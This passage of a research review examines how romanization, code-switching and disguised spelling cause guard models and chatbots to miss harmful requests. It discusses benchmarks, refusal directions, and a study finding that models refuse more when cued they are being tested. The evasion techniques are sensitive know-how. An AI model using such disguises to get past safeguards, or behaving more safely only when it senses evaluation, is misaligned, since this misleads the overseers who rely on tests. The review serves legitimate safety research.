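Romanization made PolyGuard miss 374 more unsafe prompts, and the number of severe prompts it missed almost tripled. PolyGuard also flagged 39 of the 698 safe prompts, up from 16. The model therefore got worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, rather than just becoming more lenient.

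PolyGuard missed 31% of the harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script and 57% in romanized form. The results change little when offensive prompts are included, though some people would object to counting those because a chatbot can often give a useful answer to an insulting question.

IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts after romanization, but it also flagged fewer safe ones, so part of the change is a general shift towards answering "safe". Its support for Bangla evidently didn't extend to Bangla in Latin letters. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation for Taiwan, raises a similar doubt about whether guards' official support for a language extends to its regional varieties. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless but sensitive prompts in XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, yet in Bangla script it flagged more than a tenth of BanglaShield's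 safe prompts.

Judged only on unsafe prompts, Llama Guard 3 is an exception, because it did better in romanized form, missing about 700 instead of 774. But it also flagged more safe prompts, up from about 7 to 138, and caught no more of the severe ones. Romanization therefore probably made it more likely to flag text it couldn't process well.

Gemma 4 is a more convincing exception. Its macro-F1 over the four grades was 42.9 in Bangla script and 41.6 in romanized form, a difference small enough to be chance. Romanized Bangla loses some information, since writers use the same *s* for several Bangla letters and don't mark long vowels. But Gemma received the same romanized text as the other models, so lost information can't be the main reason for their much larger drops. Gemma still missed nearly half of the unsafe prompts in every form.

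Code-switching had a much smaller effect than romanization, raising the unsafe-as-safe rate by only 2 points on average. The paper opens with an unusual case, a severe request that all six language models flagged in Bangla script but five passed in code-switched form. Macro-F1 fell by about the same amount whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. Kabir and colleagues attribute this fall to the change of form itself, but substitutions like "for" in place of "help" may have caused some of it by damaging the meaning.

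### How the models answered

The team also sent all 1,351 unsafe prompts, in each form, to the same six models as ordinary chatbot requests. Judge models labelled a reply appropriate if it gave a useful answer to an offensive prompt, or if it refused or safely redirected a harmful or severe one. Replies were appropriate 78.3% of the time for prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% for code-switched prompts and 68.0% for romanized prompts.

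That looks as if the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Four of them did, but the other two did the opposite:

| Model | Complied with harmful or severe prompts, Bangla script | Romanized | Handled offensive prompts well, Bangla script | Romanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
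| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often with romanized requests, but they also stopped giving sensible answers to the offensive prompts. Kabir and colleagues infer from this that the two models didn't understand the text, which seems right. Average compliance across all six models fell from 35.8% to 34.0%, but without these two it rose from 35.8% to 41.1%.

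The results for those four models fit the idea that safety training covers fewer written forms than the model can understand. The models complied with more of the harmful requests but handled offensive prompts about as well as before, so they could evidently read romanized Bangla.

The compliance rates are not very reliable. The two main judges agreed in only 48.2% of cases on whether a model had complied, largely because they treated partial answers and redirections differently. The team therefore uses the share of appropriate replies, on which the judges agreed more often, as its main result. The judges also graded how much help each reply gave, and found that only 5–22% of replies to harmful and severe prompts offered material or direct assistance.

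### Filtering with the model's own label

Kabir and colleagues calculated how well the models' own harm ratings would work as a safeguard. If each model had blocked every prompt it graded as harmful or severe, average compliance in Bangla script would have fallen from 35.8% to 30.2%. In the other two written forms, it would also have fallen by only 5 or 6 points.

In Bangla script, the filter would have removed only 16% of the compliance, partly because the guard models missed many prompts. But they graded about 60% of the severe prompts as harmful or severe, so the filter would have blocked at least 29% of the prompts in these two grades. Many of the blocked prompts must therefore have been ones that the model would have refused anyway.

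A separate guard helps more, though its failures also overlap with the chatbots' failures. PolyGuard passed 31% of the harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script, and the chatbots complied with 35.8% of all such prompts. If the failures were independent, PolyGuard would have passed and the chatbots would have complied with about 11% of the prompts, but the actual figure was 19.6%. For romanized prompts, the expected figure under independence was 19.4%, and the actual figure was 22.5%.

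The overlap was larger in standard Bangla script, so unusual spelling does not explain the shared failures. A more likely cause is that some prompts are mild or wrongly labelled, and both systems treat them as harmless.

The stronger guards, PolyGuard and IndicGuard, also blocked 62% and 63% of the offensive prompts in Bangla script, though Kabir and colleagues think a chatbot should answer these prompts. But the paper's unsafe-as-safe rate counts letting offensive prompts through as a mistake, so a guard with only two labels can't do well on both measures.

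### The trained classifier

Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier, also called BanglaShield, on 7,172 prompts in all three forms. It has 237 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than most of the language models in the test. Its macro-F1 was 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 in code-switched form and 84.4 in romanized form, while the best language model scored 43.9, 42.2 and 41.6. The classifier passed no more than 1% of the unsafe prompts in any form.

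The team then trained versions on one form at a time. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Training form | Bangla script test | Romanized test | Code-switched test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Code-switched | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| Romanized | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

A classifier trained only on Bangla script lost more than half of its score on romanized prompts. One trained only on romanized prompts scored 80.2 on them, 7 points below the Bangla-trained classifier's score on Bangla script. Most of the information needed to classify a prompt evidently survives romanization, and the classifier mainly has to learn the written form. Adding the other forms to the training data did not lower the score on Bangla script.

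The high scores are much less trustworthy, because the training and test prompts come from the same six datasets. The team kept each prompt's translations and duplicates in the same set as the prompt, so the classifier hadn't seen the test prompts, but it had seen hundreds of similar ones.

Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 are customer-service questions that a program made from negative product reviews using fixed templates. A classifier can recognise the template and ignore the rest. BanglaShield got all of these prompts right in every form, and the six language models averaged at least 99%. Only the other 122 safe prompts test whether a system can tell a harmless question from a harmful one on a similar subject.

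The labels also favour the trained classifier, BanglaShield. They were assigned by rule, based on each prompt's dataset and category, so every prompt in the XSafety dataset's mental health category counts as harmful, whatever its content. BanglaShield could learn these conventions from thousands of examples, while the language models were given only the names of the four grades, without definitions. When Kabir and colleagues merged the three unsafe grades into one, the language models' accuracy in Bangla script rose from 45–52% to 66–76%.

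A wrong label affects all three forms of a prompt equally, so it can't easily explain why systems miss more unsafe prompts after romanization. But it can make the miss rates too high in every form and exaggerate the advantage of a classifier that learned the same labels.

LinguaSafe, the largest of the six sources, is a harder test because its prompts span all four grades. BanglaShield's accuracy was 78.3% in Bangla script and 72.8% in romanized form, while the language models averaged 36.4% and 27.1%. Labeling every LinguaSafe prompt severe would give 42% accuracy, so the language models' low scores must partly reflect disagreement about the boundaries between grades. BanglaShield has a large lead, but this test also shares its source with the training data.

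SEALGuard, the guard model that Shan and Yang trained, shows the same weakness more clearly. It reached an F1 score of 98%, but all the safe prompts came from one dataset and all the unsafe ones from others, so it may have learned partly to recognise the datasets. To limit such shortcuts, SEA-Guard's developers used a simple program to predict each training example's label from its words, ignoring their order, and removed the examples whose labels were easiest to predict. This cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. Running a similar program on BanglaShield's test set would show how much of the 87.8 a classifier could get from the words alone.

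### What a fair replication would need

The romanized prompts all came from one translation model, so the classifier was tested on the same spelling patterns it was trained on. Real writers' spelling varies much more, and Bangla has no standard spelling in Latin letters. A replication should ask several Bangla speakers to type each prompt as they would to a friend, and ask others to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. Bilingual speakers should write the code-switched versions from scratch.

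Annotators should label each prompt individually. The safe prompts should cover the same subjects as the unsafe ones, in similar wording, so that a guard can't score well just by detecting that a prompt is a customer complaint. Researchers should test any trained classifier on prompts from datasets not used to train it, and should repeat the training several times, since Kabir and colleagues report only one run. Each result should include false alarms as well as misses.

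A Vietnamese version would take less work because SEA-SafeguardBench already has human-checked prompts. A program can remove their diacritics without error, so people would need to write only the teencode versions. The set is large enough to detect a sizeable effect. If a guard changed its verdict on one in ten of the 349 harmful prompts, the estimated change in its miss rate would be uncertain by only about 3 percentage points either way.

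## Tests of whether language models still refuse

Testing whether a chatbot refuses means interpreting the text of its reply, whereas a guard model returns a label. If a user sends a harmful request in romanized Hindi, the chatbot may refuse, give a relevant and harmful answer, or give a confused answer. A confused answer might be a translation of the request, a question about which language the request is in, or a fluent reply about something else. An attack success rate counts each reply as either a success or a failure, and studies disagree about how to count confused answers.

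### How often models are merely confused

*The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of how well language models write Indian languages in Latin letters, describes a tester asking Qwen3.5-35B for a romantic message in romanized Telugu. The model copied the English request back word for word. The copy got a perfect score on an automatic measure of similarity, but a native speaker gave it 0 out of 12. If the request had been harmful, the copy would have been neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

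Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack can overstate how often a model gives harmful answers. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 answered 3.5% of harmful Arabizi requests unsafely, misunderstood 61%, merely translated 18% and refused 17%. Counting all the non-refusals would have given a success rate of 83%. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 50% of phonetically misspelled Hindi–English requests, compared with 10% in English, and that 99% of its replies that weren't refusals stayed on topic.

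*TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, reports separate rates for refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which include misunderstandings and off-target replies. The three rates add up to 100%, and giving all of them is the clearest way to report such results. Switching from English to an African language mostly increased deflections, though harmful answers also became more common in some models.

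Small models seem especially prone to confusion. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that could call an external tool when they received a harmful request. The table covers only replies in which the models didn't call the tool, and leaves out 100 empty replies from one closed model.

| Models | Language | Refused | Confused | Partly or fully harmful |
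|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | Lao | 65.5% | 26.4% | 8.0% |
| | Haitian Creole | 54.1% | 43.3% | 2.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | Lao | 96.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| | Haitian Creole | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Closed | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two rows for the smallest models are based on only 87 and 74 replies, but the difference is large. Researchers testing models in this size range can't safely assume that a model gave a useful answer just because it didn't refuse.

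### Romanized requests and two opposite results

Minionese, the benchmark that Ifebi and colleagues presented in July 2026, makes roughly that assumption. The team took 385 harmful English requests, paired each with a harmless twin of similar length and structure, and rewrote them in four ways for 18 languages:

- In plain translation, Google Translate converted the whole text.
- In code-switching, part of the text changed language and the rest stayed in English.
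- In the change of script, a program put the translation into Latin letters, or into mostly Cyrillic letters for languages such as French.
- In round-trip translation, the text went into the other language, back into English and out again.

They sent the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Romanization had a huge effect in some languages. On Llama, 99% of the romanized Korean requests, 97% of the Chinese and 99% of the Hindi went unrefused. Two cases allow a comparison within one language:

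| Model and language | Plain translation | Round trip | Romanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Aya, Korean | 14% | 51% | 98% |

In other languages, changing the script cut the compliance rate to nearly zero. Aya and Qwen refused every request in Cyrillic French and in "romanized" Scottish Gaelic and Yorùbá. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the script a language normally uses.

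The Gaelic and Yorùbá results are hard to believe. Both languages already use Latin letters, so romanization should change little, apart from possibly removing diacritics. Yet after romanization, the share of harmful requests that Qwen did not refuse fell from 90% to 0% in Gaelic and from 75% to 0% in Yorùbá. The paper also reports that Qwen's romanized rate was 38 points below its English baseline for Yorùbá and 44 points below for Gaelic. These figures are inconsistent, because two rates of zero would be equally far below the same baseline. A data processing error seems more likely than a real effect. Refusal rates for the matching harmless requests would help settle this, but the published results cover only the harmful ones.

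The very high success rates may include harmless replies, because any reply that WildGuard, a model trained to judge safety, didn't label a refusal counted as a success. WildGuard's labels matched human judgement every time in a spot-check, but recognising refusals doesn't show that the other replies were harmful. The team removed incoherent replies, but their filter checked only the language, the validity of the characters and whether the reply had at least 20 characters. An English translation of the request, or a question about what it meant, would pass the filter and count as a success.

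*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports the opposite effect, with jailbreaks succeeding less often in romanized text. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, the average jailbreak success rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanized text, and 48.8% when prompts had some lines in each script.

The tasks in this comparison were harmless, though. Each one combined text from Wikipedia with adversarial instructions, and the model had to state in the JSON data format whether it would refuse, comply or abstain. In one published example, two Odia sentences explain how a door protects a house, and the adversarial instruction is to use a different output format. The model replied "comply", which counted as a successful attack.

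| | Ifebi and colleagues | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Harmful | Harmless task with adversarial instructions |
| Success | Any reply except a refusal | Mainly a decision to comply |
| Fluent but confused reply | Success | Abstention, unless in valid JSON |
| Hindi in native script | 15% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 75% (average of 12 models) |
| Romanized Hindi | 99% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 39% (average of 12 models) |

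A model that understands romanized text poorly will therefore score higher in the first study and lower in the second. This alone could explain why the two studies got opposite results.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in *IndicJR* comes from malformed JSON. The scoring rules count a malformed reply as an abstention, which lowers the success rate, but the published figures don't fit those rules. Llama 3.1 405B has a success rate of 92% and an abstention rate of 40%, which can't both be shares of the same prompts. Perhaps the success rate excludes abstentions, in which case malformed replies wouldn't lower it and the models must have explicitly refused more of the harmless tasks after romanization. That would be over-refusal, like Llama Guard 3 flagging safe prompts in romanized Bangla.

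Models refuse more when they have to answer in JSON. On harmless tasks without adversarial instructions, GPT-4o refused 65% when it had to answer in JSON and none when it could answer freely. With adversarial instructions and free answers, each of the 12 models complied with at least 93% of the tasks. The spelling comparison used only the JSON format, so it can't show whether romanization would affect refusals in ordinary chat.

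Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mention one harmful request that several models answered in Odia script and often refused in romanized form. They give no counts, but the example suggests that scoring may not fully explain the disagreement. A platform would most want to know how often romanization turns a refusal into a relevant harmful answer. Neither study measures this, though the Bangla tests by Kabir and colleagues come closer.

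### Looking for the missing refusal inside the model

Ifebi and colleagues also examined activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Earlier research on English had found a direction in these numbers that controls refusal. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

To find the direction *r*, the team averaged the activations for English requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for requests that it answered, and scaled the result to length 1. In their description, a model refuses a request with activation *h* when

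r · h > τ

The product on the left measures how far *h* extends along the refusal direction, and τ is a threshold. An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how this can fail. In it, *r* is (1, 0), τ is 5, and harmless requests lie near (0, 0).

| Harmful request in | Activation | Distance from harmless requests | Extent along r | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| English | (8, 1) | 8.1 | 8 | Refusal |
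| Second language | (3, 7) | 7.6 | 3 | Answer |
| Third language | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.5 | Answer |

In the second language, the model clearly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but mostly in a direction that doesn't trigger refusal. In the third, it hardly distinguishes them at all.

The team found signs of both problems. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts using only the models' activations, and measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was at least 0.85 for languages with more training data, including some in which the models refused few requests. For Yorùbá and Zulu, it fell towards 0.5 in the later layers.

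Ifebi and colleagues also compared the direction that encodes harm in English with the directions that encode it in other languages. The angle from the English direction was 40–65° for the languages with the most data and 85–90° for those with the least. A signal at 50° to the English direction has 64% of its strength along that direction, while a signal at 87° has about 5%. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too weak a signal.

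This is plausible for plain translation, but the main activation results cover only that case. The paper proposes that romanization erases the harm signal and that code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language. Both ideas are largely inferences from the refusal rates. The paper describes its evidence as correlational and leaves to future work direct tests that would change the activations and observe the effect.

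Even the translation results are open to doubt. Each harmful request differs from its harmless twin only in the words that make it harmful, so the classifiers may have detected vocabulary rather than an internal judgement about harm. The link between harm and refusal also varies between models. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen (correlation 0.53) but with a weaker one in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

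Ifebi and colleagues' explanation for romanization also casts doubt on the 97–99% rates. They call the failure "semantic recovery failure", meaning that the model doesn't recover what the text means. A model that doesn't recover the meaning of a request would rarely give a relevant harmful answer. Either many of the successes were confused replies, or the models did recover the meaning and the explanation is wrong.

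### Mixed languages and comprehension

In Minionese, code-switching had a more consistent effect than romanization. Aya did not refuse 62% of the requests that mixed English with Yorùbá, 62% of those with Zulu and 42% of those with Guaraní. For Llama, the figures were 82%, 85% and 46%. These rates may include many confused answers, because a model that doesn't know the foreign words can still reply fluently to the English part.

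In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) also measured comprehension. They took MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages including Vietnamese, and made versions that each mixed about eight languages. They scored every reply for unsafe content, refusal and relevance.

| Model | Unsafe, English → mixed | Refusal, English → mixed | Relevant, English → mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
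| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% → 30% | 99% → 53% | 94% → 65% |
| GPT-4o | 14% → 26% | 99% → 54% | 89% → 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% → 3% | 99% → 67% | 95% → 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% → 34% | 97% → 45% | 97% → 78% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20% → 47% | 94% → 52% | 90% → 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% → 43% | 97% → 54% | 91% → 70% |

GPT-4o's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but its unsafe replies rose by only 12. Counting every reply without a refusal as a successful attack would have raised the success rate from 1% to 46%.

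The three scores overlap, because a reply can refuse and still contain unsafe details. In English, 99% of GPT-4o's replies contained a refusal and 14% were unsafe, so nearly all the unsafe replies must have contained a refusal. Unsafe replies roughly doubled in most of these models. The paper's headline figure of 46.7% more successful attacks doesn't match that increase, although it equals Qwen's unsafe rate on the mixed prompts.

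A second set of mixed prompts, made from machine translations instead of human ones, better tests whether confusion explains the change, because models understood them more easily. GPT-4o's replies were relevant 87% of the time, almost as often as in English, but refusals still fell to 67% and unsafe replies rose to 23%. Confusion can hardly account for that increase, so the result supports the idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than a model can understand.

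However, GPT-4o both wrote the mixed-language prompts and scored all the replies, and hardly anyone writes a message in eight languages. Mixing two languages, as bilingual people often do, also made the tested models less safe than using one did, but the effect was smaller.

Models also did worse on harmless mixed-language questions. The share of relevant replies from GPT-4o fell from 99% in English to 83%. An operator who tested only harmful requests would miss this decline, which affects ordinary bilingual users.

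### Separating the prompt from the language

Some of these prompts are poor tests of refusal. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined the same 315 MultiJail prompts in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* GPT-5.2 rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. In one, a phrase about starting a stolen car became "warm a car".

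Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million replies from 16 hosted models, most of them at several settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations. All the text was in standard spelling. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. The probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

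The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The symbols stand for:

- θ, the model's general safety
- δ, the adjustment for that model in that language
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt
- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language (unrelated to the threshold above)
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

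With invented values of α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1, the probability of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%, because the other three terms are zero. In another language, with δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2, the sum is zero and the probability drops to 50%. A raw success rate would show only the drop in probability, but here the prompt-specific term, τ, accounts for 1.2 of the 2-point decrease in the sum.

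The team found that 44% of the prompts they compared were harder in Javanese than in English after accounting for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages, including Vietnamese. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few bad translations produced extreme values.

The same equation would work for spelling, with text without diacritics treated as the second language. If lost information caused most of the trouble, τ should be large for a few prompts whose important words become ambiguous. If the model were unfamiliar with the whole written form, nearly all prompts should be harder, and the effect should appear mainly in γ or δ.

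English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies in English were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali. Only 2.2% of the replies in their audit showed a failure to understand the language, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rate by less than a percentage point. Confusion therefore seems to be a minor problem for hosted models reading standard spelling, but it may matter more with unusual spelling, which the study didn't test.

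### Altered Chinese and an unaltered baseline

*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters on harmful Chinese prompts. It altered only the sensitive words in each prompt, using pinyin, similar-sounding or similar-looking characters, symbols, or invisible characters. About a third of the altered prompts led to unsafe answers.

The study does have an unaltered baseline, but its main results give only the relative change from it. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose by an average of 48% across six subject areas, while Hunyuan-7B's fell by 7%. Dividing each altered rate by its relative change recovers the approximate original rates:

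| Model | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 35% |
| Pangu-1B | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 39% |
| Pangu-7B | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31% | 36% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 34% | 31% |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 34% | 32% |
| MiniCPM4-8B | 37% | 39% |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 38% | 39% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39% | 36% |

(The paper's own column for the overall success rate appears to contain a different score that also counts over-refusals.)

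The five models that did best on the original wording all got worse, while the other five changed by no more than about 3 points. A ranking based on standard Chinese would therefore exaggerate the differences between models. For example, Qwen3-8B's 17-point advantage over Hunyuan-7B shrank to about 1 point. Some of this narrowing could be chance, since a model with an unusually good first result tends to do worse on any second test.

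A guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged each answer as safe or unsafe. This avoids counting confused answers as successful attacks, but groups them with refusals. The share of unsafe answers fell slightly in all three Hunyuan models, which could mean they refused more often, or understood less and gave harmless but useless answers. The judge could also have made more mistakes if it received the altered prompt, because unusual spelling can mislead guard models too.

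Success rates also varied with the question format, typically 45–65% for open-ended questions and around 30% for multiple-choice ones. A model can pick an option from a list by chance, but it usually has to understand an open-ended question to give a relevant harmful answer.

### What is known about current frontier models

Nearly all the detailed evidence on altered spelling comes from models that are old, small or both. Yoo and colleagues tested their models in May and June 2024. Minionese and CSSBench include no models above 8 billion parameters. IndicJR's hosted models include GPT-4o and Grok-4. Zhang and colleagues mostly used cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and didn't vary the spelling.

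System cards, developers' reports on a model's capabilities and safety tests, cover much stronger models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. These overall results don't include separate figures for romanized, misspelled or code-switched requests. A "harmless response" can also be a confused one, so even a high rate wouldn't prove that a model had understood a request and refused it.

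Fable 5.1 also runs with separate classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Someone testing the finished product would need to know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request, because unusual spelling may affect the two differently.

No government test of a frontier model seems to have published refusal rates for the same requests in several written forms. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides the closest evidence. In its tests, romanizing Hindi and Chinese made four closed models more likely to accept harmful requests by calling a tool. Minionese found an effect in the same direction, but these models are larger and less likely to be confused. However, a model that calls a tool may still refuse the request after it receives the tool's output.

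Stronger models should at least be confused less often. *TukaBench* found that GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer deflections than GPT-4o. In *The Invisible Gap*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote natural romanized Hindi, whereas Qwen had not even attempted the Telugu message. If models like these still refuse less often in romanized text, poor comprehension will be a much less convincing explanation.

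Laboratory tests may also make models look safer than they are in use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) took prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada and added cues that the model was being tested. Every type of cue raised the odds of refusal, more so for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. An explicit statement that the prompt was part of an evaluation had the largest effect. Prompts that a program has romanized in one uniform spelling may also look like a test, and a model could then refuse them more often than the same requests written by real users.

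## Evidence from real posts and working platforms

Real posts are less likely to look like a test to a model than prompts that a program has rewritten. They also contain spellings that a program wouldn't generate, words too new for slang dictionaries, and conversations whose context affects what people mean.

Real posts don't come with an undisguised version for comparison. If a classifier misses a disguised insult on a social network, the cause may be the disguise, the mildness of the insult, or a subject that the classifier handles badly.

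Researchers also see only what a platform has left up. Suppose users post 1,000 disguised insults, the platform's filter removes 600, and researchers collect the other 400. A new classifier that catches the same 600 and 40 of the rest would catch 64% of all 1,000 insults but score only 10% in the researchers' test. The platform's own records show what it removed and what users reported, but not the harmful posts that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, the platform would need people who read the language to label a random sample of all its posts.

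### Disguised insults on RedNote

A program inserted the homophones in ToxiCloakCN's Chinese sentences. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue that real users are more inventive and often choose replacements that sound only roughly like the original. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 comments from RedNote, a large Chinese social network, in which users replaced part of the text with similar-sounding characters, Latin letters or digits.

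Half of the comments are offensive, and the rest are harmless. Most of the harmless ones contain wordplay or typing errors, so the dataset measures false alarms as well as misses. One contains *wǒ bù Lǐ jiě*, literally "I not Miss Li", which sounds like "I don't understand". Another ends with "88", pronounced *bābā*, for "bye-bye". Three native speakers labelled every comment and agreed closely on which were offensive.

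| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1, offensive class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 16 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 66.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 67.0 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 67.2 |

All five models missed more than 40% of the offensive comments, and GPT-4o missed 56%. They misclassified far fewer of the harmless ones, so odd spelling alone didn't cause many false positives.

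The F1 scores make the models look worse than they are. A program that flagged every comment would score 66.7, almost as high as o3-mini. But it would be right only half the time, while o3-mini was right 73% of the time. The scores also can't be compared directly with those for ToxiCloakCN, which are macro-F1. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on the RedNote comments, calculated from the counts above, is about 68, compared with 73 on ToxiCloakCN's homophones.

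This comparison is weak evidence that real disguises are harder than artificial ones, though they may well be. The two datasets come from different sites. The RedNote comments were all publicly visible, so any that the platform had already removed are missing, which probably makes the remaining ones harder. But Guo and colleagues also excluded comments that were unclear without context, which makes the test easier.

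The kind of disguise mattered a lot. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 89 on comments with Latin letters but only 57 on those with replacement characters, which make up 352 of the 500. Digits and mixed disguises each appear in only about 30 comments, too few to say much. Replacing a character can leave an ordinary sentence. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, and sounds like an insult only when read aloud. When asked to explain its reasoning, GPT-4o called it a normal description.

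Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, and some of the comments use stock abbreviations that nearly always mean the same insult, so the two groups differ in more than spelling. Multilingual HateCheck found the opposite, that pinyin was harder than homophones, but it tested a smaller and older classifier that may have seen little pinyin.

The team also tried two changes to the instructions. When asked to reason step by step before answering, all five models that received this instruction missed more offensive comments. Qwen2.5-72B's misses rose from 104 to 132, while its false alarms fell from 38 to 15. In the example about the building, the reasoning justified the literal reading. However, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which are built to reason before they answer, had the highest F1 scores.

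Adding the pronunciation helped a little. When GPT-4o received each comment with its pinyin, it missed 125 offensive comments instead of 141 and flagged 9 harmless ones instead of 6. It still missed half of the offensive comments. Qwen2.5-32B's misses fell from 119 to 105, and its false alarms rose from 37 to 39. The paper says that pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the size of that loss is unknown because the comments have no undisguised versions. Since pinyin helped both models, GPT-4o's small improvement with pinyin on ToxiCloakCN seems a bit less likely to be noise.

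### Coded posts on TikTok and Bluesky

The models in the RedNote test date from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network, all in English. The task was to identify posts containing coded language, meaning any expression that hides or softens a sensitive meaning, such as "DV" for "domestic violence" or "passed away" for "died". The models were not asked to classify posts as harmful or harmless.

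Two trained annotators found coded language in 44.8% of the posts. This figure doesn't show how common coded language is on either platform, because the team chose some of the posts by searching for terms likely to be coded.

The team gave each model four examples and, in some runs, a taxonomy of 11 ways to encode a meaning, divided into 33 subtypes. These counts are calculated from the published rates:

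| Model | Coded posts missed, no taxonomy | Coded posts missed, taxonomy | Ordinary posts flagged, no taxonomy | Ordinary posts flagged, taxonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 356 | 204 | 74 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 252 | 177 | 104 | 159 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 297 | 238 | 107 | 107 |

The data included about 896 coded posts and 1,104 ordinary ones. The taxonomy helped every model find more coded posts, but two also flagged more ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 75 more coded posts but wrongly flagged 55 more ordinary ones, so its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. GPT-5.4 gained much more, especially on Bluesky, where the share of coded posts it caught rose from 55% to 79%.

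The team also tried four taxonomies that other researchers had published. Two of them made GPT-5.4 perform worse than it did with no taxonomy, and three made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse. Perhaps giving a model a list of tricks to look for makes it more likely to miss tricks that aren't on the list. A platform that includes a list of known tricks in its moderation instructions should therefore check whether the list helps.

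The table shows the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught for each kind of coding. Posts that use several kinds appear in more than one row.

| How the writer hides the meaning | Posts | No taxonomy | Taxonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emoji and other symbols | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Altered, missing or added letters | 151 | 79% | 94% |
| A description or hint instead of the name | 135 | 65% | 76% |
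| Words or characters that sound similar | 331 | 65% | 76% |
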